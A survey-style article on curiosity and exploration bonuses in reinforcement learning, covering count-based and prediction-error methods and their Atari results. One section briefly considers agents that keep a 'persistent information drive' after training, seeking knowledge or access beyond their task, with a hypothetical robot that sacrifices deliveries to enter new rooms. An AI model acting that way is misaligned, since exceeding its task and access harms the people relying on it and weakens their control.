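# Curiosity, exploration bonuses and information-gain drives in reinforcement learning agents

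## Why learning agents are given a reason to explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it a numerical reward. The method works well when rewards are frequent but can fail completely when they are rare, because an agent that has never received a reward has nothing to learn from. Since the early 1990s, researchers have addressed this by giving the agent extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations, encountering events it failed to predict, or learning how its surroundings work. This extra reward is called an exploration bonus, and people often call an agent trained with one "curious". Designers usually intend the bonus as a temporary aid to finding out how to do the task, but whether it has a lasting effect on the trained agent is harder to determine.

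### States, actions and reward

At each time step, the agent is in a state, which for now means the situation as the agent observes it, such as a position on a board or the current picture in a video game. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that in many tasks is almost always zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed. A policy can be random, giving each action a probability. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single games, and start over after each one.

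The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. With γ at 0.9, it adds a negligible 0.00003 or so. The best policy has the highest expected return. To find it, many agents estimate the return that would follow each action in each state and update these estimates from experience. Once the estimate for the last step before a reward rises, the estimate for the step before that begins to rise too, and so on backwards.

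An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated reward will never discover that an untried action was better, but an agent that always tries new things collects little reward. Textbooks call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The simplest compromise, ε-greedy, takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. This is tolerable for one-step choices. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, measure performance by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with acting optimally from the start. Over T rounds, the regret of ε-greedy grows like T to the power 2/3, while better methods achieve the square root of T. Ignoring constants, over a million rounds that is a regret of 10,000 for ε-greedy and 1,000 for the better methods.

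### A lock with twenty steps

Random exploration rarely succeeds at tasks that need a long sequence of correct actions. The standard illustration is a combination lock. At each step the agent has two actions, one that moves it forward and one that ends the attempt, and only the final step gives a reward. An agent acting at random opens a 20-step lock with probability $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576. Only about one run in a thousand gets past the first ten steps. After a million attempts, there is still a 39% chance that the agent has never opened the lock. Each extra step doubles the average number of attempts needed, so a 30-step lock takes about a billion.

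Sometimes choosing the best-looking action does not help, because every estimate is zero until the first success and no action looks better than another. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes the same point with a similar chain of states. The agent has no reward information before it first reaches the end of the chain, so its exploration until then is effectively random.

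An agent can open the lock much faster if it can tell the positions apart and remembers which action failed at each one. On every attempt, it goes to the furthest position it has reached and tries an action it has not tried there. It can make at most one mistake per position, so the lock opens by the 21st attempt at the latest, and on average by about the 11th. The random agent needs a million attempts because it treats all failures alike. A run that fails at step twelve earns the same zero reward as one that fails at step one, although it has shown eleven correct actions. Foster and Rakhlin prove a general version of this speedup for problems with a limited number of states. If the learner adds a bonus to its estimates for actions it has seldom tried, its regret grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps, whereas random trial on the lock needs exponentially many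 attempts.

The hard exploration problem that researchers have used most is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through a series of chambers, collecting keys and avoiding traps. Salimans and Chen (2018) explain in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that to earn the first reward, the player must get down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder to reach a key. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each part, and uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, which made deep reinforcement learning famous on other Atari games, scored zero on this one after 200 million frames of training, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

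Some ways around the problem need no bonus. Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and started their agent just in front of the key, where a single jump was enough to reach it. Each time the agent could succeed reliably, they moved the starting point back a little. On a lock-like test problem, this cut the training time from exponential in the number of steps to quadratic. But the method requires a recording of someone succeeding and a game that the trainer can restart from any moment. A designer can also add small rewards for progress by hand. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, object that this usually requires expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. For a navigation task, the designer may have to work out the shortest path, which the agent was meant to find.

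### Adding a reward for exploring

An intrinsic reward asks for less. It is a reward computed from the agent's own experience, such as novelty or learning, and not from success at the task. On the lock, the training program could pay 1 the first time the agent reaches a position and 0 ever after. A run that dies at step twelve now earns something, provided no earlier run got that far, and the agent has a reason to go back. The usual way to combine this with the task reward, the reward for doing what the designer wants done, is a weighted sum:

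$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

The weight β sets how much a unit of novelty reward counts relative to a unit of task reward. At β = 0, the agent trains on the task reward alone. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the formula in this form, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) balances the two rewards with a coefficient between 0 and 1, and Aubret and colleagues put a separate weight on each. The difference matters little because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratio of the weights matters as long as both are positive.

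Aubret and colleagues, following the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan, call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's history. A task reward is a fixed function of the environment, so reaching a key gives the same reward on the hundredth visit as on the first. An intrinsic reward depends on how what the agent meets now compares with what it has met before, so the reward for the same act changes during training. The word "intrinsic" is slightly misleading because it suggests a location. Hunger arises inside an animal, but Aubret and colleagues still class it as extrinsic motivation.

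An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and an exploration bonus is solving a different problem from the one its designer cares about. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a bonus that persists can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task, so the bonus's weight, β, needs to be chosen and later removed with care. The bonus is also only a stand-in for learning. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that a policy can maximise an intrinsic reward and still miss the most informative experience available to it.

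The idea of giving learning agents a reason to explore came from animal psychology. Clark Hull's theory, dominant in the 1940s, held that all behaviour serves bodily needs such as hunger, either directly or through things the animal has learned to associate with their relief. Exploration did not fit this theory well. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Harry Harlow, who introduced the term "intrinsic motivation" in 1950, found that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without any other reward. Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to be a by-product of hunger or pain, and he looked for the properties that arouse it: novelty, surprise, complexity and conflict between expectations. He also distinguished the search for a specific answer from the more diffuse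 search for stimulation that comes with boredom, a distinction that *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* still builds on. The computer scientist Andrew Barto connected this work to machine learning. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), he argues that a learning algorithm works the same way whatever produces its reward signal, so a machine analogue of curiosity needs a new source of reward but no new learning mechanism. He doubts that intrinsic and extrinsic reward can be cleanly separated, and sees them as a continuum.

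### Three things called curiosity

Because that argument is convenient, the word "curiosity" has come to mean too many things. In machine learning it can refer to a term in the training reward, a tendency of the trained policy, or a goal that the agent pursues. Psychologists have a milder version of the same problem. *Unraveling the Intricacies of Curiosity* describes it as both a lasting trait and a passing state.

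The reward term is a few lines of code in the training set-up. The agent need not observe it, and the term is no longer used once training stops. Calling an agent curious in this sense describes how a designer trained it, not how it behaves now.

Exploring can persist as a habit. For example, a delivery robot that earned a bonus in training for entering rooms it had not seen might still turn in at every open door long after the bonus is removed. It would do this because training strengthened that response. The robot need not have any aim in doing so, and it would drive past the doors if they were closed.

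If seeing new rooms were the robot's goal, it would look for a way to open them, switch to another route when one was blocked, and give up some of its deliveries to get inside. Saying that an agent has a goal is a much stronger claim than saying it has a habit, and it takes more evidence to support.

An exploration bonus need not leave an agent with a lasting habit of exploring or a goal of gathering knowledge. The agent may learn its task and then stop exploring unnecessarily during a final stretch of training on the task reward alone. Or it may keep a persistent information drive, a tendency to gather knowledge or access beyond what is useful for its task, after the bonus is removed. The most important question for the agent people end up using is how a reward term could produce such a habit or goal.

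Animals offer a partial precedent for exploration bonuses. Natural selection favours only survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that explore for its own sake. Barto describes computer simulations in which Satinder Singh and colleagues searched for the reward function that would make a learning agent fittest by a separate measure of success. Functions that also rewarded activities like exploration could outperform those that rewarded only meeting basic needs. But an animal's evolved reward signal stays with it for life, whereas an exploration bonus normally stays in the trainer's code and only its effects on the policy go with the agent.

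### Knowledge as a means and as an end

An agent may seek information because it serves another goal, which is called instrumental information-seeking, or for its own sake, which is called final information-seeking. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* uses "epistemic curiosity" in roughly the second sense, to mean investigation without an external reward.

The value of information measures the instrumental kind. It is how much better an agent expects to do at its goal if it learns something before acting. If the agent gets a single attempt at the lock, with a reward of 1 for opening it, its expected reward without any clue is about a millionth. Reading a sheet of paper in the next room that lists the right sequence would raise the expected reward to 1. The sheet is therefore worth almost the whole reward, and fetching it is worthwhile even if the detour reduces the reward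 by 0.2. The sheet is worth only 0.5 to an agent that already knows every action but the last, because that agent can expect 0.5 without it. It is worth nothing to an agent that knows the full sequence.

A second sheet beside it could list the results of twenty old coin tosses. Both sheets would hold the same amount of information, since each answers twenty yes-or-no questions that the agent could not have guessed, but the coin tosses would be useless for opening the lock. An agent that seeks information instrumentally would read only the first sheet, while one that seeks it for its own sake would have just as much reason to read the second.

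In most situations the two agents would look alike, since both read the sequence. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals, which might have found exploring rewarding only because it had once led to food. Barto recounts one piece of evidence against this explanation. A reward that an animal has learned by association loses its force unless the association is renewed from time to time, but the chance to explore kept its force without renewal.

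Persistence alone is weaker evidence in a machine that it explores for its own sake. Instrumental exploration often stops once nothing the agent could learn would change what it does. But *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes an environment where there is always a higher tier of reward to discover, and proves that any policy that eventually stops exploring there is suboptimal. For one version of this environment, the paper conjectures that an ideal agent would forever divide its time equally between exploring and using what it knows. All of that agent's exploration would serve its task, even though it never stopped.

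## Rewarding unfamiliar states by counting visits

The oldest way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is to an agent is to count its past visits. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent returns to a state, or to one like it. The standard formula is

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the state and β is the weight on the bonus. With β = 1, a state the agent has seen once earns 1, a state it has seen 4 times earns 0.5, and a state it has seen 100 times earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics. The error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so the bonus tracks how wrong the agent's estimates could still be.

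### Confidence bounds for slot machines

The idea is easiest to see in a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts and chooses one at each play. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a machine's true average exceeds its observed average by a or more after n plays of that machine is at most $e^{-2na^2}$. To keep this bound fixed as n grows, a must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

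Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, built a rule called UCB1 on this. After t plays in total, the gambler picks the machine with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average payout of machine i so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the gambler has played it. The sum is an upper confidence bound: the chance that the true average lies above it is at most $t^{-4}$. Say that after 1,000 plays machine A has averaged 0.6 over 900 plays and machine B has averaged 0.5 over 100. A scores 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87, so the gambler plays B, even though A looks better. If B had averaged only 0.3, it would score 0.67 and the gambler would stay with A.

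Auer and colleagues proved that in $t$ plays, the gambler chooses a machine whose true average is Δ below the best at most about $8 \ln t / \Delta^2$ times. With a gap of 0.1, that is at most roughly 11,000 plays in a million. Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, for any fixed set of machines. The square-root growth mentioned earlier is for the worst case, where the gaps may be tiny. In their experiments, however, a version of ε-greedy whose random exploration faded over time almost always did best, provided they tuned it for each problem. With poor tuning, its performance deteriorated quickly. Confidence bounds need much less tuning, which is their main practical advantage.

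### From slot machines to states

In a task with many states, an action can be worth trying because of where it leads, so the bonus has to enter the agent's planning. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, analysed an algorithm called MBIE-EB that does this. For every state s and action a, the agent records the number of tries n(s,a), the average reward $\hat{R}$ and the frequencies $\hat{T}$ with which each next state followed. It then solves these equations for the value of each action:

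$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

The agent always takes the action with the highest value. The middle term carries bonuses backwards from distant states, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach something it has barely tried.

In R-max, an earlier and cruder algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent assumes that any action it has not tried often enough gives the largest possible reward. After a set number of tries, it relies on what it has observed instead. In both algorithms, the agent is optimistic about what it does not know. The argument for optimism starts by supposing that the agent follows the best plan according to its optimistic model. If the plan stays among familiar actions, the model is accurate there and the plan is close to optimal. Otherwise, the agent will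 probably try an unfamiliar action and learn something. Each action needs only a limited number of tries to become familiar, so the agent can be badly wrong only a limited number of times.

Strehl and Littman made this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy falls more than ε short of optimal on no more than about

$$\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

time steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof assumes that both numbers are finite, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it can solve its whole model again whenever the model changes. It puts no limit on when the bad steps occur. An agent could act well for a long time and then blunder on reaching a new region.

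The guarantee describes how the limit on bad steps grows, but it is useless for predicting how many an agent will take. For 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula allows about 4 × 10¹⁹ bad steps. At that discount factor, the proof also requires β to be above 100, even though rewards never exceed 1 per step. The practical systems below use values of β thousands of times smaller and have no such guarantee.

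R-max has a comparable bound, but Strehl and Littman argue that MBIE, a related algorithm to MBIE-EB that uses full confidence intervals, learns faster in at least some tasks. Given a row of slot machines, R-max tries every machine equally often before settling on one, whereas an agent that uses confidence intervals stops trying a machine as soon as it is clearly worse.

### Why counts fail with images

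A table of counts works only if states recur. In a video game they rarely do, because a moving enemy or a changed score makes a new picture. Even an Atari frame shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey has about 10¹⁵⁹³ possible versions. Nearly every count is therefore zero, so nearly every picture earns the same bonus, which doesn't help the agent choose where to go.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each picture based on the pictures it has already seen. Their idea was to work out a count from how much the model changes. Let p be the probability the model gives a picture, and p′ the probability it gives the same picture after training on it once more. If the model were a simple tally, with N sightings of the picture among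 n observations, then

$$p = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The first equation gives n = N/p. Substituting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{p(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

For a picture seen once in 100 observations, p = 1/100 and p′ = 2/101. The numerator is 1/100 × 99/101 = 99/10,100, and the denominator is 2/101 − 1/100 = 99/10,100, so N is exactly 1. If the probability had risen only from 0.01 to 0.0105, the pseudo-count would be about 20, even if that exact picture had never appeared before, because the model would already have learned most of the picture's content from similar ones.

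The formula works only if seeing a picture never lowers the probability the model gives it, and if the model's learning slows down at the right rate. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which uses neural networks as the density model, stresses the second requirement. Suppose a model learned at a constant rate, moving a picture's probability 1% of the way towards 1 each time the picture appeared. A picture that made up a tenth of the agent's experience would then have a pseudo-count that stayed near 10, even after it had appeared thousands of times.

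Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-count on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at first and then grew roughly in line with the true count. It also rose slowly while the chicken waited at the start, because the two scenes are similar. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are better read as a relative measure of familiarity.

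### What the bonus achieved in Montezuma's Revenge

For the main experiment, Bellemare and colleagues trained a variant of DQN on five hard Atari games, five times each, with a bonus of

$$0.05 \,/\, \sqrt{N + 0.01}$$

The agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new picture, 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. In Montezuma's Revenge, after 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for the agent without it. The average score with the bonus was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, which was then a record.

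The researchers had also changed how the agent learned from delayed rewards. Without that change, the agent still explored far more than one with no bonus, but its score soon collapsed. When they added the bonus to a different learning algorithm, A3C, and ran it on 60 games, the number of games in which the agent did little better than random play fell from 15 to 10. But scores fell in other games, including H.E.R.O., where the average dropped from about 32,600 to 15,100 in one set of runs. A3C without the bonus had the top score in slightly more games than A3C with it. Such losses are the known risk of adding a bonus to the task reward, and *VDSC* (2024) notes that there is no settled way to choose the bonus's size.

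How fast the bonus shrinks also matters. A bonus of β/n shrinks faster than one of β/√n, and *VDSC* cites research in which it sped up learning. But Kolter and Ng proved that no bonus that small can have the kind of guarantee MBIE-EB has. In the 60-game comparison by Bellemare and colleagues, the two bonuses did equally well at 50 million frames, but β/√n was ahead at 200 million.

### Hashing and elliptical bonuses

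*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler way to count visits than a density model. A hash function turns each picture into a short code, and an ordinary table keeps a count for each code. The simplest version multiplies the picture's pixel values by k sets of random numbers and keeps only the sign of each result. Similar pictures tend to get the same signs and so share a count. With k = 16 there are 65,536 possible codes, and a larger k makes different pictures less likely to share one.

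The learner with hashed counts found the reward on several simulated control tasks where the same learner without a bonus never did. Atari results depended on what the code captured, since many pixels can change without affecting the game, while a few can show something important, such as a key. In Frostbite, the score rose from 2,869 without a bonus to 5,214 with codes from a neural network that had learned to compress the screen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 0 with codes from raw pixels, 75 with learned codes and 238 with codes from hand-designed features, all far below the pseudo-count agent.

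One response is to measure novelty in terms of features, a list of numbers φ(s) that describes the state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method that computes pseudo-counts from features. Elliptical bonuses, which come from the theory of bandits with linear payoffs, do without a density model. The agent keeps a matrix that sums up every feature vector it has seen, and the bonus measures how far a new vector points in directions that past vectors did not cover:

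$$b(s) = \sqrt{\phi(s)^{\top} \Lambda^{-1} \phi(s)}, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^{\top}$$

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has seen only the vector (1, 0), 99 times. Another (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1, while (0, 1) gets 1. The mixture (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has also never seen, gets 0.80. The bonus is called elliptical because vectors with equal bonuses lie on an ellipse. If each state has its own feature, the formula reduces to the count-based bonus, $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$. Researchers have since used both count and elliptical bonuses to train language models.

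All these methods share the weaknesses of the features they use. If the features include the images on a screen that changes at random, the agent can keep earning novelty rewards by watching the screen.

### Counting within one episode

The counts described so far cover the agent's whole training, so the bonus for a state shrinks with each visit. If an agent enters a room once per episode, the bonus for that room is only 0.01 by the 10,000th episode at β = 1. Yuan (2022) argues in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that vanishing rewards cannot sustain exploration. This is a problem if the agent still has to pass through that room to reach something new. Lifetime counts also work badly when every episode has a new map, because almost every state is then new and the counts again don't help the agent choose where to go.

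An episodic count starts from zero in each episode. The first entry to the room in any episode gives a bonus of 1 and the fourth gives 0.5, which encourages the agent to visit new places instead of circling. Never Give Up, an agent that Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. It stores a feature vector for each step of the current episode and gives a larger reward when the newest vector is far from its nearest neighbours in that store. It multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5 that is larger for states that are new over the agent's lifetime. The features come from a network trained to predict which action led from one image to the next, so they tend to leave out things the agent cannot affect.

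Mikael Henaff and colleagues published E3B in 2022 for environments that change from one episode to the next. It uses an elliptical bonus without the square root, learns its features by predicting the agent's actions, and resets the matrix at the start of each episode.

The choice of timescale affects how the trained agent behaves. By the end of training, a lifetime bonus has largely faded in well-known places, even if the designer never removes it. An episodic bonus is still at full strength in the last episode, so the final policy has been trained throughout to explore anew in every episode.

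### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, identified two further problems with rewarding agents for novelty. They call the first one detachment. For example, an agent that starts each episode between two mazes might explore half of the western maze, wander by chance into the eastern one and explore all of that. Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path to it and may have forgotten the way, so it has no incentive to return.

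The other problem, derailment, arises because agents usually explore by mixing random actions into the behavior they have learned. If reaching a promising state takes 100 exact actions and the agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal random move at each step, it gets there in 0.6% of attempts. MBIE-EB avoids much of this by planning a route to the unfamiliar state. A deep learning agent must first reach a new state by chance to earn the bonus there, then repeat the journey many times to learn it.

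Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how it reached them. To keep the archive small, it groups similar states into cells, for instance by shrinking the screen until similar frames look the same. It then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, usually favouring those with few visits. In the Atari version the weight is $1/\sqrt{C+1}$, where C is the number of times the search has seen the cell.
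2. Return to it without exploring on the way, by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 mostly repeated random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

This produces recordings of successful play, which may fail if anything in the game changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy on a version of the game with added randomness, using a modified form of Salimans and Chen's method, which starts training near the end of a recording and moves the starting point backwards. The visit counts are used to choose where to search but aren't part of the reward, so the policy learns from the game's own score.

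*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) compared Go-Explore with a count-based bonus in a simulated task where a robot arm must put an object on a particular shelf. Both methods used the same cells, and the bonus was $1/\sqrt{n}$. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames. The agent with the bonus found no reward in 2 billion frames and never learned to grasp the object reliably, although it earned a bonus for touching it. Go-Explore had one advantage in this comparison, since it could restore saved simulator states and the other agent could not. A version of Go-Explore that has to return to cells using a learned policy still averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, so restoring saved states does not account for all of its success. But that version used cells built from hand-picked information such as the room number and the player's position.

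### The Atari scores as history

| Method | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge | Training frames |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, from Tang and colleagues | 0 | 200 million |
| Hashed counts, hand-designed features, from Tang and colleagues | 238 | 200 million |
| Pseudo-counts, from Bellemare and colleagues | 3,439 | 100 million |
| Go-Explore, cells from pixels, from Ecoffet and colleagues | 43,791 | about 30 billion |
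| Go-Explore, cells from hand-picked information, from Ecoffet and colleagues | 1,731,645 | about 20 billion |

An average human scores 4,753, and the human record was 1.2 million. Go-Explore leads partly because it had far more experience, and its frame counts include the ten searches that supplied its recordings. The rows also differ in their learning algorithms and in how the researchers added randomness to the game, so small gaps between scores are meaningless.

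Later methods have surpassed these scores. Go-Explore beat the pseudo-count record, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) listed Go-Explore among the best methods for hard-exploration games. Agent57, a successor to Never Give Up, also passed the human benchmark on the full set of Atari games in 2020, though Ecoffet and colleagues note that it was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. Once agents had beaten the benchmark, much exploration research moved to environments that change in every episode and to language models.

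## Rewarding what the agent fails to predict

How often an agent has seen something is only a rough guide to how much it still has to learn about it. Prediction-error curiosity measures this more directly. The agent trains a model of its surroundings, and its intrinsic reward at each step is the model's error in predicting what came next. The agent earns almost nothing for entering a new corridor that looks and works like twenty others, but it still earns a reward for using a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict, even after a hundred uses.

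### Schmidhuber's curious controller

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1990. His system has two neural networks: a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and a controller, which chooses the actions. As Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains, the controller earns a reward whenever the model's expectations fail to match reality. The usual measure of the mismatch is the squared error

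$$r_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is what the agent observed and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is what the model predicted. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives almost the same formula.

The reward fades because the model learns from the same events that produce it. Suppose a switch always turns on a lamp, and the model codes "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. It starts by predicting 0.5, and each press moves its prediction halfway to the correct value. If the reward is the squared prediction error, the first four presses earn 0.25, 0.063, 0.016 and 0.004. By then, almost any other action would earn more, so the controller learns to leave the switch alone, which Schmidhuber called getting "bored".

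The controller maximises the error that the model minimises. Schmidhuber argues in a later review, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), that the same principle applies to image generators trained against a second network, which is trained to detect their fakes.

If the switch tosses a coin instead, the best possible prediction is 0.5 and every press earns 0.25 forever. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber admits that his first scheme "optimistically assumes" that the model will improve wherever its error is high. It may not improve if the events are random or if the model is too simple to learn them. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) makes this assumption explicit by subtracting the error that a fully trained model would still make from the model's current error. Schmidhuber's formula is the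 special case in which the subtracted error is zero. Zero is correct for the lamp, but for the coin the corrected reward would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In 1991, Schmidhuber changed the reward to the model's improvement, or learning progress.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting images pixel by pixel makes the problem worse. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. They wanted the model to predict only things the agent can control or that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

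Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, has three parts:

1. The encoder turns each observation s into a shorter list of features, φ(s). In their experiments an observation was four grey images of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, and the encoder reduced it to 288.
2. The inverse model takes the features before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. Training it also trains the encoder.
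3. The forward model takes the features before the step and the action, and predicts the features after it.

The reward is the forward model's squared error, scaled by a constant η:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2} \lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The inverse model is used only to shape the encoder's features. The position of the leaves doesn't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. The inverse model also prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features. An encoder trained only to minimize the forward model's error could do this, because the error would then be zero everywhere.

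The inverse model doesn't need information about the leaves, but nothing in its training penalises irrelevant information, so uncontrollable noise can stay in the features and keep the reward high. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) calls this weakness underfiltering.

The features can also leave out things that matter. The other driver's car can hit the agent, but seeing it rarely helps identify which action the agent took, so the encoder may drop it along with the leaves. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives an example with six positions in a ring, where one action moves the agent forward and the other moves it back. An encoder could give the same features to the two positions in each opposite pair (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6), and the inverse model would still identify every action correctly. With those features, an agent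 that knew only half of the ring would earn no bonus for discovering the other half.

One fix is to predict actions from observations several steps apart. There are proofs that this works, but *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that they assume a finite number of states and actions, which a robot with continuous movements does not have.

### Tests in VizDoom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a 3-D environment based on the game Doom. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. When the agent started 270 steps away by the best route, the A3C learning algorithm never found the vest without a bonus, but A3C with ICM found it every time. From 350 steps away, ICM achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. A version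 that predicted pixels succeeded from 270 steps but never from 350.

Two further tests help to explain the result. When white noise covered 40% of the image, ICM still achieved a perfect score from 270 steps away, but the pixel version struggled. The inverse model is meant to filter out distractions like this noise, which the agent could not influence. Pathak and colleagues also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest, so the benefit came from what the reward measured.

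With curiosity as its only reward, the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It also learned to kill and dodge enemies, although it received no direct reward for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying confines the agent to a small part of the game that it can already predict, so it earns more curiosity reward by staying alive.

They then ran the trained policy on other levels without further training, and so without any curiosity reward. The policy had covered an average distance of 711 on Level 1. It covered 319 on Level 3, which has similar daytime colours, but only 32 on Level 2, which is set at night. An agent trained from scratch on Level 3 with curiosity covered only 42, even after more than three times as much training. So a policy can keep exploring in a new place without a reward for exploring. This looks like a habit tied to familiar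 images, since a change of colours was enough to disrupt it.

More training with the curiosity reward on Level 3 reduced the distance from 319 to 98. The agent could not get past one difficult point and had already learned to predict most of what came before it, so its reward was close to zero and its policy slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. This is the vanishing-reward problem Yuan describes, which affects prediction errors as well as counts. The agent kept its habit when training stopped, but the habit weakened when training continued with almost no reward. The experiment had no task reward, so it does not show what happens when a task reward takes over from curiosity.

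### Random network distillation

ICM tries to filter randomness out of the thing it predicts. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, instead chose a prediction problem whose answer is never random. Their method, RND, starts with a target network whose weights are set at random and never change. For each observation x, it outputs a list of numbers f(x) that mean nothing in particular. A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The reward is the predictor's error:

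$$r = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, so it gives a rough indication of how many similar images the predictor has been trained on. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, and unfamiliar inputs would then no longer produce large errors, but ordinary training did not generalise that far in this test.

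The researchers list four reasons why any prediction can be wrong:

| Cause of error | Effect of RND |
|---|---|
| The predictor has seen too few similar examples | Kept, because this is the novelty signal |
| The correct answer is random | Removed, because the target always gives the same answer for the same input |
| The predictor lacks information, or is too simple to represent the answer | Removed, if the predictor can represent the target network |
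| Training fails to find the best predictor | Left in place |

The observations themselves can still be random, so a screen that keeps changing remains a problem for RND, as it is for counts.

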